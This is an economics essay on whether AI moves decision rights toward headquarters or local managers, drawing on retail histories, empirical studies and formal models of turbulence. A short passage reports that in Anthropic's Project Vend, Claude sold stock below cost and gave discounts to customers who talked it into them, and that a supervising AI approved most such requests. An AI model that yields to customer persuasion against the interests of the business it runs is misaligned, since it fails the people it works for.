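In his published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralize organizations but describes three forces that push the other way. One is that tacit knowledge often sits at headquarters. He points out that managers at a franchise chain's head office know a lot about marketing and supply chains that they have never fully written down, while the franchise manual already covers many of each outlet's decisions. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, it might therefore spread more knowledge from headquarters than from the branches. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand, plan stock and analyze customers without belonging to a chain.

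The second force is that AI gives individuals abilities that once required a large organization. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. The third force is the rapid diffusion of AI, which would give many people these abilities.

Suppose a franchised café pays a royalty of 30,000 a year. If the owner left the chain, they would save the royalty but lose 10,000 in bulk discounts and 15,000 in profit from customers who come for the brand. They would also have to replace the chain's forecasting and marketing. If a consultant charges 25,000 a year for that work, the owner would lose 20,000 a year by leaving. If AI does it for 2,000, the owner would gain 3,000. The chain could then keep the café by cutting the royalty to 26,000, which would leave the owner with 4,000 more profit a year.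 AI can therefore strengthen a local owner's position even if nobody leaves.

The same figures show that AI can't supply everything a chain does. It can replace know-how, but bulk discounts depend on size and the brand belongs to the chain. The owner also needs access to an AI with the same knowledge as headquarters. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe "machine-tacit" knowledge, which a model can use but not explain, and which anyone can transfer by copying the model's weights. But a chain that has trained a model on sales at 1,000 branches can keep the weights to itself and offer its franchisees only a service that it can switch off.

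#### The reply from interdependence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how could move from the center to local decision-makers, but they argue that central control would still have an advantage where local decisions strongly affect one another. At an airline with connecting flights, for example, AI might teach each pilot everything the operations center knows about weather and fuel. But a captain who waits 30 minutes for late passengers may make travelers miss connections at three other airports, and somebody has to weigh those effects together. Two hairdressers in different towns have little effect on each other, so more knowledge in each salon makes a center less necessary.

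But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig define strong interdependence partly by low local autonomy, and Goldfarb's first two forces would raise that autonomy. The reply therefore holds where managers, like the pilots, would still depend on the center even if they had all its knowledge. It is weaker where managers depend on the center mainly for its expertise.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that AI will make one-person billion-dollar companies possible. Goldfarb says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this idea as a sign of centralization, but he thinks it could equally be radical decentralization. Both readings can be right, one for the company and the other for the industry. A company of one person and many AI agents is completely centralized inside, but if 200 such companies replaced ten large chains, the industry would probably be less concentrated.

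### Does it matter whether AI can work alone?

Who gains from AI depends on whether it advises people or does their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies this by adding AI to Garicano's hierarchy. Each person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. People with less knowledge become workers, and those with more become solvers who help them. Firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. Non-autonomous agents can only advise, while autonomous ones can also work alone.

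The table shows results calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations for autonomous AI, assuming that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and that each request for help takes half a unit of a solver's time. Earnings are in units of one completed job.

| Person's knowledge | Earnings before AI | With AI that knows 0.425 | With AI that knows 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
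| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The weaker AI competes with workers for routine jobs and leads the best solvers to switch from helping people to supervising AI. The person who knows nothing then gets less expert help and earns less. The stronger AI gives that person a good adviser but lowers the pay of people whose knowledge it matches. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases.

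If the stronger AI can work alone, it can earn 0.85 that way, so nobody will rent it out as an adviser for less. A worker who knows nothing needs half an adviser's time, and with that help produces 0.85, pays 0.425 for the advice and keeps 0.425. If the AI can only advise, and computing power is abundant enough to cost nothing, competition between firms raises that worker's pay to 0.85. Ide and Talamàs find that non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI produces more output overall and mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

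In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2025) also report that advanced autonomous AI makes firms larger and more decentralized, while basic autonomous AI does the opposite. In a knowledge hierarchy, a firm is more decentralized when its workers solve more problems without asking for help. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig did not predict this combination of larger firms and more local problem-solving.

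These results are more about knowledge and pay than about decision rights. The model does not distinguish between an autonomous agent that belongs to the café's owner and one that belongs to headquarters. A law that allowed AI only to advise might raise the pay of less skilled workers without giving them a say over budgets or products. The model also assumes that every firm can rent the same AI at the same price, which is a strong version of Goldfarb's third force.

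### How widely has AI spread?

Goldfarb's evidence for rapid diffusion ends in 2024. He notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch and that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. He says continued diffusion will depend on competition between AI developers and on rules that permit open models. Prices and access to the best models also matter.

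The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply in recent years. If the price of answering a hard question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, almost any café owner could afford to ask a thousand of them, because the total would drop from $300 to 40 cents.

Headquarters pays the lower price too. If a chain asked 1,000 questions about each of its 1,000 cafés, its bill would fall from $300,000 to $400. Cheap AI removes a barrier for small firms, but it also makes close central supervision affordable. Whether the balance shifts toward local owners depends on whether they or headquarters gain more from the questions they can now ask.

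Local decision-makers may not have access to the best models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have tended to trail the best closed ones. A lag of a few months would hardly matter for ordering milk, but it could matter a great deal to an independent trader or a security firm whose rivals have the newer model. Developers can also keep their strongest models to themselves, which would leave local users further behind than a comparison of released models suggests.

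Open weights limit what an AI supplier can demand. Large models need expensive hardware, so most small firms will rent them. But several hosts can offer the same open model, and a café owner who dislikes one host's terms can move to another. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which most large companies were designing their applications so that they could easily switch models. Chatterji and colleagues warn that if a few firms control transformative AI, they will raise costs and lower margins for the businesses that use it. If a good open model is only a few months behind a supplier's own model, the supplier can charge extra mainly for that lead. That would address part of Acemoglu's worry about an industry led by companies that centralize information.

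A general model would be only a partial answer, because it comes without the chain's sales records, supplier contracts or customers. Chatterji and colleagues expect internal data to do more to set a firm apart once every firm has the same AI. They are also unsure whether startups or incumbents will adopt AI faster. Startups have no old routines to rebuild, but large firms may have better access to computing power and closer relations with AI developers. The spread of models is therefore good evidence for Goldfarb's second force, that individuals gain new abilities, but weaker evidence that headquarters' own knowledge will flow outward.

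### Platforms and the rights they keep

Goldfarb argues that online platforms prove coordination doesn't require central decisions. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give millions of small sellers tools for logistics, payments and analytics. In his account, the platform coordinates while independent entrepreneurs make the business decisions. He also cites suggestive evidence from Bryan Stroube and Gary Dushnitsky that Shopify has increased entrepreneurship among historically underrepresented groups.

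Sellers on a typical marketplace make only some of the decisions themselves. They choose what to offer, how much to stock and what to charge, but the platform sets the fees, ranks the search results and decides when to suspend an account. The platform can usually change its terms as well, which gives it much of the residual control that Grossman and Hart associate with ownership.

Suppose a seller buys lamps for 12 each and pays the platform 3 per sale. At a price of 20, the platform shows the lamp on its first page and 100 people buy it, for a profit of 500. At 22, the lamp drops to the fifth page and only 10 people buy it, for a profit of 70. If customers would have bought nearly as many lamps at 22 had the lamp stayed on the first page, the platform's algorithm has in effect set the price. The seller has formal authority over the price, but whoever designs the ranking has much of the real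 authority.

AI could strengthen either sellers or the platforms they sell on. A seller's AI can compare fees across platforms, write product pages for all of them and spot a change in the rankings within hours. The platform's AI can watch every seller at once and work out how high a fee each will tolerate. The outcome depends heavily on whether the seller can leave. A seller who leaves must start again unless they have their customers' contact details and can take those customers to another site, like Grossman and Hart's insurance agent with a client list.

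A merchant with a Shopify store has a separate shop and usually deals with its customers directly, but it has to attract them itself. A marketplace brings in the customers, so it has more power over which merchants they see. Open-weight models make it easier for a merchant to replace an AI supplier, but they help much less with replacing a marketplace where the buyers already are.

Platforms also make it harder to judge how centralized an industry is. If 1,000 sellers each have 0.1 percent of the lamp market, the usual measures of market concentration are very low. But if they all sell through the same platform, one company can change the fees and rankings for the entire market overnight.

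## Have computers and AI already moved decisions to the center?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that economic decisions were already shifting toward the center before transformative AI, and that AI would speed up the shift. They rely on the histories of a few retailers and statistics about the growth of large firms. The histories are more useful for tracing decision rights, because they describe particular decisions and who made them.

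### Who decided when to bake the cookies?

In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a program to tell its stores when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to push, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Through the program, headquarters now made decisions that store managers used to make. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," the co-founder Debbi Fields said in 1987.

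A patent by Fields, Quinn and Tondevold, *Product demand system and method*, describes how such a program works. It looks up the sales pattern for that type of day, such as a Saturday or Thanksgiving, and applies it to the day's sales forecast. After adjusting for things like the number of ovens, it displays how much of each product to make and when. As the day goes on, it compares actual sales with the forecast and revises the plan.

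Suppose the forecast is 100 cookies by noon and 150 afterwards, and the program changes the afternoon plan only if morning sales differ from the forecast by more than 20 percent. If the store sells 130 by noon, 30 percent above the forecast, the program raises the afternoon figure by 30 percent, to 195. If the store sells 110, the plan stays the same. If it sells only 60, the program cuts the afternoon figure by 40 percent, to 90, then raises it by a "growth factor". With a factor of 10 percent, the store would bake for 99. Whoever sets that factor decides how much every store adds back to its reduced forecast after a bad morning.

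According to the patent, a busload of customers can make simple forecasts inaccurate. A manager who saw the bus leave would know the rush was over, but the program would have only the sales figures.

Store managers kept some discretion. In 1986 Debbi Fields said the company's success depended on people because so much of the daily work in the stores was "judgment calls", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. This fits her 1987 remark if the program planned the baking while managers dealt with staff, customers and quality.

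The chain grew to nearly 800 company-owned stores. Heavy debt and falling sales in a recession then led it to hand nearly 80 percent of the company to its lenders, as the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper* reported. By September 1993 it was replacing employee managers with franchisees in 250 outlets, according to SUCCESS (1993), a business magazine. But it kept the software, which still projected how many cookies a franchisee should bake in the next hour. Much of the production planning therefore stayed at the center even in stores that franchisees owned.

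Sales rose 17 percent in the franchised outlets that used the system. One franchisee, Michael Zreik, doubled sales at a California store after buying it in 1992. Zreik took sample trays to local businesses, and a bank ordered $1,000 worth of cookies. "An employee isn't going to do that kind of marketing," Zreik told the magazine. Property rights theory predicts this kind of extra effort from an owner. However, the figures come from an article promoting franchising and don't separate the effect of ownership from that of the software.

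### Who decided what Walmart sold?

Starting in 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, which could then see each item's sales in each store. Its Retail Link system added automatic reordering and gave suppliers access to the data. According to a Frontline report quoted by Time (2012), development of Retail Link began in 1985 and eventually cost $4 billion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig date its launch to 1991.

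In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account, specialists at headquarters, rather than store managers, decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities. Software then generated each store's replenishment orders, automating much of the routine reordering.

Suppliers did some of this work too. *Wal Mart*, a document from the networking company Cisco, describes how suppliers dialed into the database to see each store's sales and stock, then planned deliveries with Walmart's buyers. A manufacturer's employee could help decide how much detergent went to a store in Ohio. But Time reports that the system gave Walmart unprecedented control over its suppliers.

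Walmart still held each store responsible for its results. A case study from the Tuck School of Business describes each store as an "investment center", which the company judged on its profit relative to the money invested in its inventory. Employees also received half of the savings when theft fell in their store. Judging a store this way makes most sense if the people there can affect its profit, for instance through staffing, displays and security.

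Walmart later moved some authority back toward its markets. RetailWire's *Wal-Mart Builds to Suit* reports that when the company had about 3,400 US stores, it transferred 27 regional general managers from Bentonville to the regions they ran. It also enlarged its local marketing teams and gave them more say over which products to promote. The relocated managers were local only in a relative sense, since one of them was in charge of 132 stores.

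Both companies centralized important decisions with the help of computers, but neither centralized everything or moved steadily in one direction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose these cases to illustrate centralization. They could have illustrated the opposite with J.C. Penney, which used a satellite link to give store managers more choice.

### Larger firms and local discretion

The statistics cover far more companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collect these figures for the United States, most of them about retailing.

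| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four-firm concentration ratio in retail | Under 15% in the 1970s | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Single-store businesses' share of retail sales and jobs | About half in 1977 | About a third in 2007 |
| Share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | Over half in 1982 | About a quarter in 2017 |
| Purchases added to a company that a private-equity firm already owned, as a share of all buyouts | 43% in 2002 | Almost 72% in 2020 |
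| Ten largest firms' share of US stock-market value | About 19% in 2010 | About 38% in 2025 |

The four-firm concentration ratio is the share of sales that goes to the four largest firms. Figures for a whole sector often average this ratio over narrower lines of business, such as groceries or furniture, so a retail figure of 40 percent doesn't necessarily mean that four companies make 40 percent of all US retail sales. Across the private sector, the ratio has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

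National concentration can rise even if shoppers have as many choices as before. Imagine 100 towns of equal size, each with its own grocer that sells 60 percent of the town's food. Each grocer has 0.6 percent of the national market. If one chain buys all 100, its national share is 60 percent, but the largest grocer's share in each town is unchanged. Something like this seems to have happened in American retailing. Smith and Ocampo, whom Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, attribute most of the rise in national retail concentration after 1990 to retailers expanding into new areas.

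The concentration ratio would be the same whether the former owners stayed on and chose the vegetables themselves or headquarters chose them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also count franchising among the centralized business models that reshaped retailing, even though each franchised outlet has its own owner.

#### Did information technology make firms larger?

Several studies connect the growth of large firms to computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than employees. James Bessen found that large investments in software predicted later gains in market share. Because the investments came first, Bessen's result supports the idea that software helps firms grow, though a company might also buy software because it already plans to expand.

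A firm's size can also lead it to adopt technology. If a forecasting system costs $1 million, it costs $100,000 per store for a chain of ten and $1,000 per store for a chain of 1,000. The larger chain is more likely to buy it even if the system adds nothing to its growth. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that larger firms have consistently adopted AI earlier than smaller ones across countries and industries.

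Walmart's growth had causes besides its data. The company opened stores so close together that they took sales from each other. The economist Thomas Holmes inferred from this that dense networks of stores brought large benefits, which probably went well beyond cheaper trucking. A retailer could gain from nearby warehouses and shared management even if every store chose its own goods.

IT therefore probably helped firms grow larger, but it is uncertain by how much, and larger firms are only indirect evidence of less local discretion. Researchers have to study how decisions are made within firms to find out whether managers lost authority.

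### Flatter firms and stronger chief executives

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) tracked the management structure of more than 300 large US companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose sharply, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter.

A company usually needs fewer levels of managers when each manager supervises more people. With 4,096 front-line workers, it needs six levels if each manager supervises four people, but only four levels if each supervises eight. Managers in the flatter company have less time for each subordinate, which is a reason to delegate. But if software does much of the monitoring, a manager can supervise more people without giving them more freedom.

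*The Flattened Firm* (Wulf, 2012) presents evidence that flatter firms can have more control and decision-making at the top, which challenges many commentators' view that companies were flattening to push decisions down. Many of the new posts reporting to the chief executive were for heads of functions such as finance or human resources, whose authority extends across the whole company. If a company removes the regional director who used to approve a café's new oven, the approval may pass down to the café manager or up to the finance chief, and you can't tell which from the number of layers.

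### Analytics and the authority of managers

More direct evidence comes from predictive analytics, the use of statistical models, including machine learning, to forecast from past data. *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) uses confidential Census data on more than 25,000 US manufacturing plants. Plants that made more use of predictive analytics delegated fewer decisions to local managers and spent less on managers' pay. Headquarters also had more control over what data these plants gathered. According to a summary from the University of North Carolina's Kenan Institute, the decisions that moved from plants to headquarters included marketing and staffing.

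In the same study, plants that used more predictive analytics had more accurate performance targets and tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured results. Better forecasts would make it harder for someone like the dairy manager to argue for an easy target. Using data this way also resembles algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks or evaluates workers. The Kenan Institute warns in its summary that real-time data may "Uberize" the workforce.

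Labro and colleagues report an association, which could have several causes. An earlier version, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, compared 2010 with 2015 and found that analytics use was highest in settings that included stable industries. If conditions rarely change, headquarters may need less local knowledge even without the new technology. A headquarters that already makes most decisions also has more use for forecasts. Still, the study is a much closer test of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction than any concentration figure, because it measures delegation directly.

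*HR analytics* (Lehmann, 2026), a Swiss study, found the opposite for a different tool. Organizations that analyzed data about their staff had more decentralized decision-making, on both operational and strategic matters. Lehmann had expected two opposing effects. Analytics can reduce the local manager's information advantage, which favors central decisions. It can also give local managers new information and make it easier for headquarters to check what they do, which makes delegating less risky.

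Lehmann used a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of which organizations adopt analytics with a model of how they assign decisions. For the estimate to be reliable, only one of the models has to be right, but the data must cover the important differences between adopters and non-adopters. As with the factory software, trust in managers could explain both adoption and how decisions are assigned, and the method can't correct for trust if the data don't measure it.

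The two studies may both be right, because a forecast of a plant's output helps headquarters set targets, while data on why people quit may be most useful to the manager who works with them. Ascani (2026) describes research in which business-intelligence systems, which collect and display company data, increase the autonomy of operational managers. Bloom and colleagues likewise found that ERP software was associated with more autonomy for plant managers. Together, these findings make it unlikely that better data always centralize authority.

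### What happens when firms adopt AI?

Little research has measured how current AI affects decision rights inside firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list this as a question for future research. The large studies since then mostly cover how much people use AI and how well it works.

McElheran and colleagues surveyed US manufacturing plants with the Census Bureau in 2021 and estimate that about 23 percent used some form of AI. Most of those plants used it lightly, and the survey predates today's language models. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33 percent lower productivity, though early adopters that survived tended to grow faster later. The losses were concentrated in older plants, where about half of the loss came with dropping structured management practices, such as regular reviews of performance.

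Without these practices, managers could lose access to local knowledge. McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant, studied in earlier research, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. If AI displaced this routine, managers might learn less from workers, but the plant manager could still have the same authority to hire staff or buy a machine.

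McElheran and colleagues also argue that industries could become less concentrated in the long run if established firms lose more than young ones when they adopt AI. If adoption is equally hard for all firms, the largest would benefit sooner because they can spread the cost over more output.

#### Choosing the tool and making the decision

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses surveys of more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10 percent to over 27 percent. By early 2026, the share was a little over 40 percent among senior leaders but only in the low twenties among employees who managed nobody. Employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after accounting for differences such as demographics.

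These results show that management influences who uses AI, which is different from who makes operating decisions. A café chain might centralize the choice of tool by requiring every branch to use the same scheduling program, but let managers change the schedule it proposes. Another might let managers choose any AI they like, but centralize spending by requiring approval for every purchase over $500.

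In *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, McElheran (2014) found that most firms with several sites split even the right to buy IT between headquarters and the sites. Sites tended to buy their own where adapting to local conditions was valuable, and headquarters tended to buy where coordination within the firm mattered more.

A program can have most of the practical influence over decisions even when managers have the formal authority to overrule it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer where a model recommends which of nearly half a million parts each store should stock. An average store has room for about 25,000, and a handful of managers may override the model for thousands of stores. If there were 5,000 stores, the model would be filling 125 million places on the shelves. Ten managers who each checked 100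 of them a day would need more than 300 years to check them all once.

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, found that decision-makers who were free to ignore data-driven recommendations often did, partly because they had other goals in mind. On the whole, they did not achieve those goals substantially better. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, is more favorable to human judgment. It reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had badly designed incentives.

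### An AI that runs the shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, rather than just make recommendations. In the experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to customers who talked it into them.

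In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools and added shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became much rarer. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the AI shopkeeper, but it approved far more requests for generous treatment of customers than it refused. Better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, seem to have helped more than the AI chief executive did.

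Project Vend shows that a company can give an AI system a shop manager's decisions as well as the paperwork. But it is a demonstration with a few small shops, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used. It had no comparison group of human shopkeepers and didn't measure how authority changes when an existing business adopts AI.

Whether that counts as centralization depends on how the company uses the system. A chain with 1,000 shops could give every copy of the model the same price list and the same orders. It could also let each copy choose its shop's stock after talking to the customers there. The decisions would then stay in the shop, even though no person there made them.

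## Why would turbulence make local decisions more valuable?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to gain value in periods of turbulence, when the conditions that affect a decision change quickly and unpredictably. But nothing in their model changes over time. The coordination gain, local autonomy and headquarters' processing capacity are fixed numbers, so the model can't show how much turbulence it would take to favor local decisions. Other economic models can show this, and some imply that turbulence may favor central ones.

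During the depression of 1920–21, managers at the chemical company DuPont argued over whether to centralize or decentralize decisions. Early in 1920 a committee of young managers had proposed giving each product line its own head, who could adapt to conditions in that market. Senior managers objected that the company would lose the efficiency of its central departments, and wanted to send headquarters better information instead. By 1921 DuPont was making heavy losses on everything except explosives. One senior manager, Frederik Pickard, called for a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis. Another, H. Fletcher Brown, thought the business would adjust better if it decentralized, and in September 1921 his side won. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) takes this story from the historian Alfred Chandler and calls the two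 positions the "centralist" and "localist" views.

### Acting on old information

Suppose a café's ideal amount of soup changes by a random amount each day, with variance *v*, independently of other days. The variances of independent changes add up, so if headquarters acts on figures that are *d* days old, its expected squared error is *vd*. Headquarters also gains *g* from coordination, perhaps by combining deliveries to several branches. The manager acts on today's conditions, which avoids the error but forgoes the coordination gain. If each unit of squared error costs one unit of money, headquarters does better when *g* is larger than *vd*.

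| Daily variance (*v*) | Delay in days (*d*) | Loss from delay (*vd*) | Coordination gain (*g*) | Who decides better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Headquarters |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | Manager |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Headquarters |

These numbers are hypothetical. Tripling the variance gives the manager the advantage, and then cutting the delay to one day returns it to headquarters. A center can therefore cope with a lot of turbulence if it responds quickly, or with a long delay if conditions hardly change.

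The calculation assumes that changes last. If soup sales fall on a hot day and recover the next, headquarters can ignore its old figures and order the usual amount. Its expected squared error is then at most the ordinary variance of daily sales. If that variance is 5, a headquarters with a coordination gain of 6 does better than local decisions even if its figures are a year old. Long delays do the most damage when changes are both unpredictable and lasting, as when a rival café opens across the road.

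Some communication delay is physically unavoidable. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 21 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that requests instructions has to wait about 8 to 42 minutes for an answer. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the shorter range as the round-trip time, but at the speed of light it is the one-way time.) A rover whose wheels start to slip has to respond without waiting for instructions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention examples on Earth, combat drones and automated trading, where milliseconds can matter. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a controller 4,000 kilometers away needs at least 40 milliseconds to receive a report and reply. That delay doesn't matter for a soup order, but it is too long for a trading program competing with one located next to the exchange.

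In most companies, people cause far more delay than physics does. DuPont took more than a year to decide on the young managers' proposal.

### When noise hides a bad decision

Turbulence can weaken a center even if information reaches it immediately. In Aghion and colleagues' model, which builds on Aghion and Tirole's work on authority, the center has trouble telling whether a manager has made a good decision.

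Suppose the manager of an industrial bakery can use spare oven time for rolls or cakes. The manager knows which would earn more at this plant, but also has a favorite. With probability *q*, the favorite is the more profitable choice. Otherwise, choosing it costs the firm *k*. If headquarters delegates the decision, the manager chooses the favorite, and the firm loses (1 − *q*)*k* on average.

Headquarters can instead keep the right to overrule the manager and pay *m* to study the early results. Let *P*(*u*) be the chance that these results reveal a bad choice in time to correct it. This chance falls as the noise in the results, *u*, rises. Monitoring saves (1 − *q*)*kP*(*u*) on average, so delegation is better when

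*m* > (1 − *q*)*kP*(*u*).

With *q* = 0.7, *k* = 100 and *m* = 12, monitoring saves 30 and costs 12 in a calm market where it always exposes a bad choice. If the market becomes so noisy that monitoring exposes only a quarter of bad choices, it saves 7.5, which is less than it costs. Monitoring is worth its cost only when it exposes more than 40 percent of bad choices.

Noise lowers the detection rate. Suppose the plant takes 110 a week on average after a good choice and 100 after a bad one. If takings vary by up to 5 either way, the two ranges don't overlap and headquarters can always tell which choice the manager made. If takings vary by up to 20, a bad choice can bring in anything from 80 to 120 and a good one anything from 90 to 130. Headquarters can then be sure a choice was bad only if takings fall below 90, which happens after a quarter of bad choices if all amounts between 80 and 120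 are equally likely. Aghion and colleagues' formula gives 40 percent for this case, apparently because it treats every amount from 80 to 130 as equally likely. This doesn't affect their conclusion, which requires only that detection gets harder as noise increases.

The manager in this model behaves the same way in calm and turbulent markets. Delegation becomes better in turbulent markets only because supervision is no longer worth its cost. This claim is narrower than that of Hayek, who thought the knowledge of people on the spot mattered more when conditions changed.

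A recession may also raise *k*, because headquarters needs to cancel projects and lay off staff while local managers want to protect them. If *k* doubles to 200 in the noisy market, monitoring saves 15 and is worthwhile again. These two effects of a recession oppose each other, and the theory doesn't determine which is stronger. In a 2017 draft, Aghion and colleagues suggested that bad times might instead lower *k*, because managers who fear bankruptcy are more careful with the firm's money. Their evidence from the recession that began in 2008 favors the localist view for the average firm, though they expect decentralization to be the wrong choice in many settings.

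### Setting a price or ordering a quantity

A center can also set a price and let producers decide how much to make, as Lange proposed for socialist managers. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares this with ordering a fixed quantity. The two methods give the same result if the center knows all the costs and benefits, but they differ when producers discover their true costs only after the center has set the price or quantity.

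Let σ² be the variance of the center's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. *C*″ measures how quickly marginal cost rises as output grows. *B*″ measures how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes, and is negative because each extra loaf of bread is worth less than the last. Weitzman found that the advantage of setting a price is approximately

σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²).

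Suppose a city buys bread from one bakery, *C*″ is 1, and an unexpected rise in the price of flour adds 2 to the cost of every unit. A bakery with a fixed order still bakes the planned amount. A bakery with a fixed price bakes 2 units less, which brings its marginal cost back down to the price. The first bit of bread it cuts would have cost 2 more than the bread's planned value, and this excess falls steadily to zero by the last bit. The cut therefore saves an average of 1 on each of the 2 units, or 2 in total.

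But bread becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. If *B*″ is −0.5, the missing bread is worth on average 0.5 more per unit than the city had planned on, so the city loses 1 and the price is still better than the fixed order by 1. If *B*″ is −3, the missing bread is worth 3 more per unit, so the city loses 6 and the fixed order is better by 4. The results are the same if costs unexpectedly fall by the same amount.

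| How quickly extra bread loses value | Advantage of a price when σ² = 4 | Advantage of a price when σ² = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*B*″ = −0.5) | +1 | +4 |
| Quickly (*B*″ = −3) | −4 | −16 |

More uncertainty widens the gap between local and central choice, so it strengthens the case for local choice only where local choice was already better. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because neither a fixed price nor a fixed order responds to it. Local choice helps only with changes that the local person can see and has a reason to act on.

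Weitzman gives the example of an emergency airlift that needs a certain number of flights. If the organizers offered a price per flight, they might get far more planes than they could use, or disastrously few. If they ordered airlines to supply the planes, they probably wouldn't get the cheapest ones, but they would get the right number. Specialized ball bearings inside General Motors or the Soviet industrial system are a similar case, because a shortage can leave machines idle all along the production line, while a surplus just sits in storage. He also noted that companies almost never run themselves by internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning.

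Prices do better than orders when substitutes are easy to find. If a firm can buy or sell any number of bearings outside at the going price, one more bearing is always worth that price, so *B*″ is zero. Substitutes take time to find, so Weitzman expected benefits to be less sensitive to the exact quantity in the long run. A sudden shock may therefore favor orders for the first few weeks and local choice later.

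### Adapting without leaving others behind

In many firms, one person's adjustment forces others to adjust too. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, cite an account of camera design at Kodak, where separate groups worked on the parts at the same time. The groups kept making changes, many of them improvements, without telling each other, and the finished parts usually didn't fit together.

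A company can prevent this by making everyone keep to the original design. That requires no further communication, but it wastes whatever the groups learn along the way. The company can instead let the groups adapt, and either have them talk more or give each group a larger share of the camera so that fewer people need to hear about each change. Dessein and Santos find that as conditions become more uncertain, the best organization gives employees more flexibility and broader jobs. Compromises tend to do worse than either extreme, because flexibility is worth more when jobs are broad and communication is good.

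Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, use a similar model to ask whether a local manager or headquarters should respond to local changes. Think of the clothing manager in a department store. This manager sees every change in local demand, but other departments learn how the manager has responded only with probability *p*. Headquarters notices a change with probability *s*, but can always get the other departments to go along with its response. Let σ² be the variance of the local changes and β the cost of departments being out of step. In the simplest case, the manager takes full account of the trouble that a response causes elsewhere in the store. The expected losses are then

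σ²*b*/(1 + *b*) if the manager decides, where *b* = β(1 − *p*), and

σ²(1 − *s*) if headquarters decides.

The table uses *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5.

| Need for coordination | Variance of local changes | Loss if the manager decides | Loss if headquarters decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (β = 1) | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Low (β = 1) | 12 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| High (β = 8) | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| High (β = 8) | 12 | 9.6 | 6.0 |

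As in Weitzman's model, turbulence increases whatever advantage one side already has. It can also change who should decide if one side does the work more cheaply. Suppose a task needs little coordination and headquarters can do it for 1 less than the manager. At a variance of 3, headquarters should decide, since its net loss is 0.5 and the manager's is 1. At a variance of 12, the manager should decide, with a loss of 4 against 5. Turbulence has the opposite effect when the need for coordination is high and headquarters costs 2 more than the manager. The manager is then better at a variance of 3, with a loss of 2.4 against 3.5, and headquarters is better at 12, with a loss of 8 against 9.6.

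Headquarters can make better decisions even though it knows less, because a manager who worries about other departments adapts too little. In this model the manager goes only 1/(1 + *b*) of the way toward what local conditions call for, which is a fifth of the way when β is 8. Headquarters misses half of the changes but responds fully to the others. In a related result, Alonso and colleagues (2015) find that tougher competition, which makes adapting more important, can be a reason to centralize.

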